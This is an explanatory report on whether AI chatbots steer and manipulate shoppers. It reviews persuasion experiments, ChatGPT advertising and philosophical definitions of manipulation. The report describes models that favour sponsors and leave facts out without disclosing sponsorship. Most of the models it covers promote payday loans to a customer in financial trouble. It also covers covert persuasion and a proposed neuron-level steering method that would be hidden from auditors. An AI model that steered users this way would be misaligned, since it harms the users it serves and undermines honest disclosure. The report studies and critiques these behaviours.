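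All of this assumes that the best frame differs from person to person. If some customers instead respond strongly to any frame and others to none, choosing between frames gains nothing. A seller would still want to know which customers respond.

### Personalized nudges before chatbots

People respond differently to the same nudge. *Nudge me right* (Peer, Egelman and colleagues, 2020) cites two trials that show this. In one, letters telling people how many of their neighbours had paid their taxes worked on most taxpayers but provoked a negative reaction among the 5 percent with the largest debts. In the other, comparing households' electricity use with that of others affected only liberal households.

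Peer and colleagues tested whether such differences could help choose a nudge. In their first experiment, about 1,800 Americans imagined that they were changing the password of an email account. Everyone saw a message that their first password was too weak, and most participants also got one of five nudges. One nudge, a strength meter, improved passwords only among people who thought relatively little about future consequences or who relied heavily on others when making decisions.

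The second experiment, with 931 new participants, used only two nudges: the meter and an estimate of how long a hacker would need to crack the password. One group got one of the two at random. Another got whichever one a computer predicted would work better for each person, based on their answers to questionnaires about how they made decisions. The researchers estimated that an attacker with ten rented servers would need about 74 days to crack the typical password in the personalized group, 18 days in the random group and 7 days in a group with no nudge.

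Beating a random nudge is a weak test of personalization, because a sensible designer would give everyone the nudge that works best overall, which in this case was the cracking time. Peer and colleagues also compared personalization with giving everyone that nudge, and the personalized group still did better, with an average strength of 14.22 against 12.61 on a logarithmic scale.

This gain is suspiciously large. The computer predicted that the cracking time would be the better nudge for 85 percent of people, so most of the personalized group probably saw the same nudge as the comparison group. If the other 15 percent produced the whole difference, the meter must have improved each of their passwords by nearly 11 points, or about one and a half standard deviations. The low end of the margin of error for the average gain is 0.26 points, which would require an improvement of less than 2 points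 for each of them and is much more plausible.

Questionnaires are also impractical for most businesses. *Towards Practical Personalized Security Nudge Schemes*, a 2022 conference paper, proposes using behaviour that information systems already log instead. Hartwig and Reuter (2022) tested a new chart of password strength on 1,012 people, grouped by how they make decisions and process information. The chart was moderately effective, and players of role-playing games particularly liked it. The differences that matter to a designer may therefore not be the ones psychologists usually measure, although liking a chart doesn't mean someone will choose a better password.

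In *Large Language Models Enable Personalized Nudges to Promote Carbon Offsetting*, Maksimenko, Xin and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate how people decide, which avoided the need for large amounts of behavioural data. They used the results to design personalized decoys for air travellers. A decoy is an extra option that makes another one look better, such as a small carbon offset that costs almost as much as a large one.

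In surveys of 3,495 people in five countries, personalized decoys raised offsetting rates by 3 to 7 percent compared with a uniform design. The gains came mainly from travellers with little trust in offset programmes. People may be less willing to pay for offsets when they buy a real ticket than when they answer a survey.

### The dispute over AI messages

Language models have made it much cheaper to write a separate message for each person. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, the marketing researcher Teeny calls this "the industrialization of influence". Cheap tailoring is profitable even if it makes messages only slightly more effective, so its spread does not prove that it works well.

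Some of the evidence that tailoring works comes from tests of written advertisements, though nobody in these tests bought anything. When ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for a weekend in Rome to suit each reader's most pronounced personality trait, readers said they would pay $117 more for the trip than readers of a generic advertisement. The same approach produced no clear gain for Nike trainers. In another test, people found iPhone advertisements more persuasive when the text matched how extraverted they were, but they were not clearly willing to pay more.

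Two of the researchers who ran the e-book experiment had earlier tested tailoring in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating.

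When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when they debated a human who didn't have them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the increase was 22 percent, which could have been chance. The two figures imply that the facts raised GPT-4's odds by roughly half, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.04). The same facts did not measurably help human debaters.

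It isn't clear how GPT-4 used the information. Its language was very similar with and without it on the measures Salvi and colleagues used, such as analytical style and readability. Those measures could easily miss a well-chosen example, so GPT-4 may still have tailored its messages.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a much larger project. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues in total. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with those details and nine demographic and political facts, or used the same information to select the most promising of several draft replies.

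On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply instructing them to be persuasive. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review article, proposes classifying experiments on personalized persuasion by, among other things, the source and type of personal information used, which differ considerably between experiments.

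| Setting | What the system used | What it adapted | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Questionnaires about decision-making | Choice between two nudges | About four times as long to crack as with a random nudge |
| Carbon offsets | Simulated decisions | Decoy option | 3–7% more offsetting than with a uniform design |
| Advertisements | One personality trait | Text of the advertisement | Clear for a trip to Rome, unclear for trainers |
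| Debates | Six demographic facts | Arguments | About 50% higher odds of agreement |
| Political conversations | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Arguments | 0.43 pp on top of 8.5 pp |

Sample size explains the conflict between the last two results better than differences in the information the models had. The models in the British project often had more information about people than GPT-4 did in the debates, but gained less from it. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their two GPT-4 groups, and a result that barely reaches significance in a small sample often overstates the true effect. For political arguments, the estimate from Hackenburg and colleagues deserves more weight.

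But their 0.43 points measure only the value of information about the person beyond what that person says in the conversation. Models without this extra information still read people's replies and could respond to them. In the same project, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52 percent. Conversations also contain more information than a short message, so responsiveness can't explain the whole advantage. Still, a chatbot may do most of its useful tailoring without a profile, by answering the objection someone has just raised.

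### From politics to purchases

Personal information may be more useful for selling products than for making political arguments. An argument for a tax is largely the same for everyone, but a pushchair's weight matters a great deal to someone who lives on the fourth floor without a lift and hardly at all to someone who has one. The useful information here is a practical need rather than a personality trait or an age group. In the e-book experiment, the models linked sponsored books to readers' tastes, but the researchers did not randomly vary this tactic, so the experiment can't isolate its effect.

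This kind of tailoring can also help the buyer. A customer who lives on the fourth floor benefits from hearing how much each pushchair weighs. But the chatbot can also serve the shop by leaving facts out, and a profile can help it choose which ones. If the chatbot knows that a customer has a lift, it can skip the sponsored pushchair's weight and focus on its brakes.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, published in July 2026, is closer to shopping than the political experiments are. A language model wrote each user an explanation of each recommended item, framing the item in a particular way or mentioning what other people do. Both nudges remained effective when the text varied from person to person. The paper suggests personalization as a possible reason, since each message concerned an option that already fitted the user's preferences.

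The experiment with fitness trackers and weight-loss medication also does not show whether tailoring makes a message work better, because it had no untailored version for comparison. All three of its assistants had information about the participant's personality.

Some of the best evidence involving real money suggests that tailoring is not essential. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children. They traced the AI's advantage over experts in debates to how much information it could supply and how quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

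A donation differs from a purchase because the donor gets no product to compare with others. But the finding fits the fund experiment, where chatbots wrote longer replies than human advisers and mentioned fees more often. A shop may sell more by giving its chatbot a detailed product database than by buying customer profiles.

### One open conversation or eight weeks of hints

A chatbot that someone uses every day can also repeat its message and wait for a good moment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this approach with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

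The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation.

The two approaches differed in more than secrecy, since the covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when the subject came up, while the open conversation was devoted to it. The covert chatbot's small effect could mean that hints are weak, that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a chatbot argue covertly in a conversation they had set on the same subject.

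The distinction matters for shopping because the subject comes up in every conversation. Someone who asks a shop's AI assistant for a pushchair has already started the conversation the seller wants. In the e-book experiment, concealed persuasion was weaker than open persuasion but still doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The eight-week result is more reassuring about general-purpose chatbots that insert a brand into conversations about cooking or homework than about shopping assistants.

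Persuasion also has to last longer in politics than in sales. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. A political campaign would lose more than half of its gain, but a seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays or the return period ends.

The shopping and fund experiments described earlier let the model and the user determine the timing within a conversation, so they don't show which moment works best. The closest test is the basket game, in which people followed a random suggestion more often when it came before their first choice than after it. A shop could test timing directly by showing a purchase button after the second message to some customers and after the eighth to others. To learn whether timing affects tired people differently, it would also have to record who had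 mentioned being tired.

### Who is easier to move, and can a system find them?

Nudges don't always have the most effect on the people who seem most vulnerable. The mild dark pattern described earlier worked especially well on people with less education, but the personalized carbon-offset nudges worked mainly on sceptics, perhaps because many of the people who trusted the programmes would have paid anyway. In the fund experiment, the more financially literate investors had the most to lose from bad advice, because they usually chose correctly without it.

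Strong opinions might offer some protection. In the debates, GPT-4's advantage with personal facts was no longer statistically significant on the topics where opinions were strongest. The estimated increase in the odds was still 64 percent, but the margin of error ran from a 15 percent decrease to a 216 percent increase, so the result is compatible with anything from strong protection to none. Even if strong opinions do protect people, few people hold one about a product such as a pushchair.

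A large shift in behavior also doesn't always cause large harm. Two customers may be equally easy to talk into spending another €50, but the one who is short of money suffers more from it. Peer and colleagues worry that personalized nudges could exploit people with low incomes, who may have less attention to give a decision because they are worried about money. European law gives some vulnerable consumers special protection, but a seller's system could find people in difficulty without using any legal category.

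Tailoring a message depends partly on inferring personal traits. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which language models and other AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, social media posts and pictures. But a trait is useful to a seller only if it predicts how someone will respond to a message, and learning whether it does takes experiments on many customers.

Suppose 20 percent of a shop's customers buy a product, and the shop wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a message that raises this by 3 percentage points. It needs about 6,000 conversations, half with the message and half without. If the shop wants the same chance of detecting that the effect is 3 points larger for one half of its customers than for the other, it needs about 24,000, because each effect is estimated from only half the data and the uncertainty in both carries into the comparison.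 If one of the groups is only a tenth of customers, it needs about 67,000. A small shop could not run such tests for many traits, but a large platform could.

Temporary states are easier to detect because people often mention them, as the exhausted parent did. A model can respond to such a remark without any profile or earlier experiment, but the response may not increase sales.

An algorithm can end up targeting people in financial difficulty even if no one at the shop intended it or told it to. If a bandit algorithm gets its reward from purchases and its data includes whether a customer has mentioned debts, it may learn that customers who have done so often buy when offered instalments. It would then make those offers more often to the people who can least afford them.

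## Do chatbots on the market already steer buyers?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers instructed the chatbot to steer people. Companies rarely publish their system prompts, which makes it harder to tell whether chatbots on the market do the same. ChatGPT now carries advertising, and many models will favour a sponsor if the operator hints that they should. Neither fact shows that a company sells influence over its chatbot's answers.

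### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August the ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reported that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. In September, Rijo's *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries* (2026) reported that only people on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads.

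ChatGPT selects ads by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past responses to ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone looking up recipes, for example, may see an ad for a meal kit. The labeled ad appears below the answer. OpenAI states that ads do not influence answers. According to a help page from June, ads also run on separate systems, and advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI also promised to keep ads away from topics such as health and politics, and its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, still restrict ads in sensitive conversations.

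If OpenAI keeps to this, its sponsors get a good screen position but no help from the model's arguments. In the e-book experiment, position alone had a small effect, while the arguments had a large one. The ads are still more than static banners, though. According to OpenAI's guidance for advertisers, the system uses the context and intent of the conversation to select ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". In August the company told marketers that ads could reach people in moments that "shape decisions". OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format on 5 October that appears while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes it as advertising in the processing time between prompts, when the user has little else to look at.

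OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them, but it gave no figures. A low dismissal rate could also mean that people ignore the ads. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* noted in August that the company's privacy claims were unaudited statements of principle.

Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe carried ads before ChatGPT did. Both were already using people's chat history to personalize advertising when *Ads that Talk Back* appeared in 2024.

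### Shopping features and checkouts

ChatGPT's product suggestions are separate from its ads. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from retailers such as Etsy without leaving the chat. Search Engine Land reported that merchants paid a small fee for each purchase and that OpenAI said products with Instant Checkout got no preferential ranking. But according to The Keyword's *OpenAI partners with Shopify for merchants to sell directly on ChatGPT*, ChatGPT ranked merchants selling the same product partly by whether they supported Instant Checkout, along with price, availability and reliability. OpenAI therefore had a small financial interest in which merchant made the sale.

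On 24 March 2026, OpenAI shifted its attention from checkout to product discovery. It said Instant Checkout "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide" (MacRumors, *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout*, 2026). Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports early signs that shoppers preferred to pay in the usual way, and disagreement among retailers such as Walmart and Gap about who should control the checkout.

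The newer features compare products side by side. TechInformed reports that OpenAI says these results are not ads and that partnerships do not influence them. But ChatGPT may simplify a product's description and add model-generated labels such as "Budget-friendly", which are a form of framing even when nobody has paid for them.

Keeping ads apart from answers helps less when the operator also sells the products. Amazon's assistant, Rufus, answers questions in Amazon's own shop, and a bank's assistant may discuss the bank's own accounts and funds. Both operators have a reason to steer buyers even without outside advertisers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore judge shopping and travel assistants by the same standards as chatbots that carry ads.

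### When the operator profits from the expensive flight

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as assistants for a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for help, the model could choose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the tests with the same prompts, gives the prices as $1,200–1,500 for the sponsored flight and $500–700 for the cheaper one, with comparable schedules. The software picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards famous airlines could not produce the result.

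Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. The researchers recorded whether the model mentioned the sponsored one anyway, whether it described it more favourably, and whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the expensive flight | Brought up the sponsored flight uninvited | Then described it more favourably | Then did not disclose the sponsorship |
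|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover richer and poorer customers and, for most models, different amounts of reasoning before the answer. The figures here come from the study's results table. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the study's text gives lower rates of bringing up the sponsored flight (28 and 50 percent) than the table does.

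Of these five models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight least often, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed the sponsor hardest and was the most open about the sponsorship. A single score for "steering" would hide this difference. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any reply, so the models steered through emphasis and omission, like the assistant selling the €289 pushchair.

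The models also treated customers differently without being told to. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of customers whose messages suggested a well-paid job and to 49 percent of those who seemed poor. This may be a crude adjustment for income, since $700 matters less to a rich traveller, but the rich travellers hadn't asked to pay more.

A third test involved a more harmful product, payday loans, which are short-term and very expensive. A customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in at most 1 percent of trials. Each of the other nine models did so in more than 60 percent, although that condition gave them a good reason to refuse.

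An operator can try to protect customers by telling the model to consider only their interests. This worked at least partly with many of the models, but it often backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time in several conditions. Companies would have to test such an instruction on their own model before relying on it.

In a replication, Maier, Sopa and colleagues tested ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI. The models recommended the expensive flight between 17 and 81 percent of the time, with an average of 47 percent for the open models. That average fell to 1 percent when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. Such measurements are easily distorted. The first attempt produced a rate of only 4.7 percent because the model judging the replies ran out of space before it reached a verdict.

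In the payday-loan test, the open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts may be too high because they come from a keyword search that also counted replies mentioning payday loans to warn against them. The researchers checked 30 replies and concluded that such warnings were rare, but finding no errors in a sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10 percent.

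Both studies used simulated customers, and the best-known models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. They show that a hint is enough to make many models favour a sponsor, but not whether Amazon, a bank or an airline gives its assistant such a hint.

### Habits learned in training

A chatbot's bias can come from its operator's instructions, but it may also come from preferences the model learned in training. Such preferences may explain why ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini led shoppers to spend more on clothes in Zac and Gal's experiment.

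*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for six dark patterns by sending them 660 prompts without any operator's instructions. Other models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48 percent of them on average. The most common was "sneaking" (79 percent), in which the model changes the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it. The least common was sycophancy (13 percent).

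The category closest to shopping is brand bias, in which a chatbot favours its own developer's products, for instance when a user asks it to rank chatbots. It appeared in 29 percent of replies on average, but in 64 percent for GPT-4, 10 percent for Claude 3 Haiku and 1 percent for Mistral 7B. That spread suggests that training a language model doesn't inevitably produce brand bias. The figures don't show whether anyone at OpenAI intended the bias, because a model could also learn to favour ChatGPT from text on the internet.

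Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to provoke dark patterns, so the 48 percent figure does not estimate how often people encounter them in ordinary use. Each test was also a single exchange, and all 14 models are now old. Gemini, one of the judges, rated brand bias in Gemini models more leniently than the other judges did. The best reading is that models can favour a brand even when nobody has paid for it or told them to sell, and that how often they do so differs greatly between developers.

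Some bad recommendations benefit nobody. When the Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy, the chatbots gave very different answers and sometimes recommended computers that did not exist, according to Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*.

### Sellers who write for the model

Sellers can influence a chatbot without paying its operator, because the model uses what they publish as input. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, after the search engine optimization they have long used to rise in Google's results. Swissinfo reported in August 2026 that companies in the United States, Germany, Britain and France were investing heavily in it, while most Swiss companies were only starting.

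The methods range from harmless to fraudulent. OpenAI tells merchants that more complete product data improves ranking, and the added details also help customers if they are true. Other companies court independent reviewers. Heather Holmes, who co-founded a public-relations agency and so has an interest in the claim, told Swissinfo that most of the material AI systems cite comes from such reviews. Consumer organizations warn of fake reviews planted on sites such as Reddit for chatbots to find. The Etsy listings described earlier suggest that some sellers already write with AI readers in mind. Buying agents that act without a person reading along raise the same problem.

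Sellers can influence a chatbot's recommendations even when the company operating it doesn't want to steer buyers. The company could truthfully promise that the chatbot's answers contain no advertising, and the chatbot could still recommend a product based on fake reviews.

### What people ask, and what they do next

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 cases from April 2023 to July 2025 in which someone asked an AI assistant about something they might buy. More than half were about places to stay. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers, and the conversations came from Aiso's database.

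The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of the 67 cases. In one case it directed the user away from a hotel they had named, but it never advised a user to drop or postpone the purchase. Only 18 users wrote again about the same purchase. They asked for more options, prices or cancellation terms, and one rejected the suggested hotels as too expensive and too far away. No user reported buying anything.

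Users who never reported a purchase may still have bought something, since they had no reason to return and tell the chatbot. The study also has no control group, and a single AI assistant labelled the conversations without a human check. The study gives a fair picture of how such conversations go, but it can't measure whether chatbots steer buyers.

Survey figures are much higher. Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5 percent of Americans who used AI at least occasionally said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said they had decided against a purchase because of one. Such figures cover everything a person remembers, so they can be high even if few conversations lead to a purchase. If each conversation about a purchase has a probability *q* of leading to one, the probability of at least one purchase in *m* independent conversations is 1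 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With *q* at 4 percent and 20 conversations, this probability is 56 percent.

### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers with access to a model can separate the three sources of bias by changing one thing at a time. They can remove the system prompt, swap the brand names on two otherwise identical listings, or reword a listing without changing the brand. They can't remove a commercial chatbot's system prompt, because the operator controls it. Kran and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own tests.

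In future, auditors might not be able to detect steering by reading the system prompt alone. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning influence over a model's internal workings to advertisers. The method finds the units inside the model that affect how readily it recommends a particular brand, and strengthens them for the winning advertiser. These changes would not appear in the system prompt. Nothing in the paper suggests that a company has adopted the method.

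Outsiders also can't see which conversations ended in a purchase. In September, Rijo found almost no public data on how ChatGPT's ads performed outside the United States and Britain. A company that has records of both the conversations and the sales could learn which wording sells best, while researchers see at most the wording. Francesco Salvi, who led the e-book experiment, told Swissinfo that it is hard to trust a chatbot not to manipulate people unless outside auditors can inspect the model.

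Outsiders can partly test OpenAI's promise about its answers, because people on the Free plan can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages. Researchers could open many similar accounts, turn ads off in a random half, ask all of them the same shopping questions and count how often the answers favour companies that advertise. A difference between the two groups would be strong evidence against the promise. If they found none, OpenAI could still be favouring advertisers equally in both groups.

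## When is steering manipulation, and how can it be measured?

Evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers would show steering, but not necessarily manipulation. A salesperson who persuades a customer with accurate facts and a sound argument is also steering. Manipulation works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what counts as doing that. Their disagreement affects measurement, because a researcher who thinks manipulation must be hidden will ask users what they noticed, while one who thinks it can be open will examine the chatbot's arguments.

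### Four definitions of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. The weakness may be a bias that most people share, such as susceptibility to framing, or something personal, such as a fear or a shortage of money. By this test, nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they work in the open and help people think. Putting healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though Susser and colleagues add that its benefits may justify it.

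But plenty of manipulation is easy to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging as examples. A chatbot nags when it keeps returning to an offer the customer has declined. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) describes a fictional marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

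Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, a car dealer's trick stops being manipulation as soon as the buyer sees through it. Lawmakers might then decide to teach customers to spot tricks instead of stopping dealers from using them. Susser and colleagues would call the failed trick attempted manipulation, which seems right. But that answer doesn't cover the marketing expert, because the advertisements did influence her.

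The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to cause faulty mental states. A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters little to the choice. This definition covers manipulation with true statements, such as a list of rival products' minor flaws. It doesn't easily cover nagging, which can wear down people whose beliefs are all correct, so Noggle's 2025 version adds the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. Supporters of this approach disagree about whether the mental state must be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. The factual standard is easier to apply to a chatbot because it doesn't require working out what the model believes.

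Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator picks a method because it will work, and doesn't care whether it also shows the person their reasons to act. People with good intentions can be careless in this sense. Parents who trick a small child into going to bed care about the child's sleep, but not about whether the trick explains why sleep is good. Klenk suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible.

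Cass Sunstein, co-author of *Nudge*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation (*Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, 2015). *Defining Manipulation* (2025) changes the wording to influence that does not respect that capacity. The word "sufficiently" is deliberately vague, because manipulation comes in degrees. Suppose officials warn people that failing to do something will triple their risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from one to three in 100,000. The warning is true, but Sunstein considers it at least mildly manipulative, since the plain numbers would alarm hardly anyone. Klenk objects that many harmless influences don't aim at reflection either.

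All four definitions were written with human manipulators in mind, and Sunstein's requires manipulation to be intentional. An operator who writes a sales target into the system prompt supplies that intention. But if training has merely biased a model toward expensive brands, there may be no intention at all, even though the customer loses just as much money. Measures based on the chatbot's behaviour and its effects avoid this problem because they don't depend on intention.

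### Two test cases

Two results described earlier are good test cases: many people chose sponsored e-books despite the labels, and a chatbot covertly steered investors toward the better index fund. Whether these count as manipulation depends on the definition.

| Manipulation is | Openly labelled promotion that still works | Covert push toward the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No, unless the sales tactics stay hidden | Yes, if it exploits a weakness |
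| Causing a faulty mental state (Noggle) | Yes, if one-sided caveats distort the reader's attention | No, if the investor chooses for good reasons |
| Carelessness about revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if the model would use the same pitch for any sponsored book | Yes, if the model would use the same pitch for the worse fund |
| Failing to engage reflection (Sunstein) | To some degree, depending on how fair a comparison the reader gets | Yes, if the chatbot discourages comparison |

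A sponsorship label shows who benefits from a recommendation but not how the model argues for it. Readers who know that a book is sponsored may still not notice that the model adds a caveat to every book except that one. Recommendations of the labelled e-books might therefore count as manipulation even under the hidden-influence definition.

The fund chatbot used a questionable method to reach a good result when it promoted the better fund. Its instructions discouraged the calculations that would have proved which fund was better. The same instructions applied when it promoted the worse fund, so the method was used regardless of whether it revealed the investors' reasons to them. By Klenk's definition, the chatbot manipulated both groups. Sunstein would probably agree, and he holds that manipulation can leave people better off, for example by getting them to buy a car they end up enjoying.

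According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers argue that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. One common view is that manipulation always counts against an action, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. On this view, a bank that covertly promotes the better fund would be doing something slightly wrong, particularly as it could show each investor both totals. Sunstein finds the ethical objection strongest when manipulators serve themselves and succeed in bypassing deliberation. A bank that covertly promotes its worse fund fits that description much better.

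### The defence that something has to come first

Thaler and Sunstein's claim that no design is neutral can also serve as a defence against the charge of manipulation. Even a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one first. If some influence is inevitable, it may seem unfair to call a deliberate choice manipulative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example. Jones is on a crowded underground train, on the way to a job interview, and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The crowd made some bumping inevitable, but it doesn't excuse this bump, which Jones could have avoided. Similarly, a shop has to put some pushchair first, but it doesn't have to choose the one whose manufacturer paid.

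The story doesn't show that all deliberate framing is wrong. Jones could have stood still and bumped people only by accident, whereas the doctor has to choose some wording, and choosing it carefully is surely better than choosing it at random. So the defence is strong when every available design has some influence and the designer picks one that helps people compare their options, but weak when the designer avoids an available design that is more even-handed. For example, a shop's AI assistant doesn't have to attach caveats only to the rival pushchairs, or show its purchase button just after a parent has mentioned being exhausted.

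### From definitions to measurements

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill, for example, argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to. Researchers do something similar when they measure manipulation, because each measure detects one feature and misses others.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm, which helps to sort these measures. Under the definitions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), manipulation always causes process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's ability to decide for themselves. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the new belief or choice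 is bad for the person.

Researchers usually measure outcomes by comparing people's choices with those of a control group. They often report this difference, a system's efficacy, as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and a 30 percent chance means odds of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429. A rise from 20 to 30 percent gives an odds ratio of 0.429 / 0.25 = 1.71.

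Odds ratios are easy to misread. The odds ratio in this example is 1.71, but the percentage grew by a factor of only 1.5. The same odds ratio could also describe a rise from 2 to 3.4 percent or from 50 to 63 percent. In the choice formula used earlier, the change in an option's score is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 0.54 here.

We can't tell manipulation from good advice just by measuring how much people's choices change, because both can change them. The size of the measured change also depends on what the control group saw. The same chatbot will appear to have a larger effect when the control group sees a neutral list of products than when it sees a one-sided brochure.

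Counting how often people choose a dominated option (one that is worse for everyone than another on offer), as in the fund experiment, avoids disputes about taste. But real shops seldom sell such an option. The count also misses cases where customers are steered to a good product that doesn't suit them, or manipulated into choosing the better option.

The obvious way to test for hidden influence is to ask users whether they noticed any steering, and most of the e-book readers reported none. This measure misses pressure that people notice and give in to anyway. A low detection rate could also mean either that the steering was well hidden or that there was none. Researchers need a control group to learn how often people suspect a chatbot that isn't steering them.

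Regret is closer to Sunstein's view that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards often marks manipulation. Researchers can look for regret by revealing the steering and letting people choose again, as they did with the e-books. But counting changed choices misses people who don't mind having been manipulated, and it doesn't show whose resentment is justified.

Evidence of process harm has to come from the conversation itself. Researchers usually estimate a model's propensity to manipulate by counting the manipulative techniques in its replies, as DarkBench does. Developers can do this before anyone uses the product. The count doesn't measure whether the techniques work, and it misses any that aren't on the researchers' list.

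### A test in three countries

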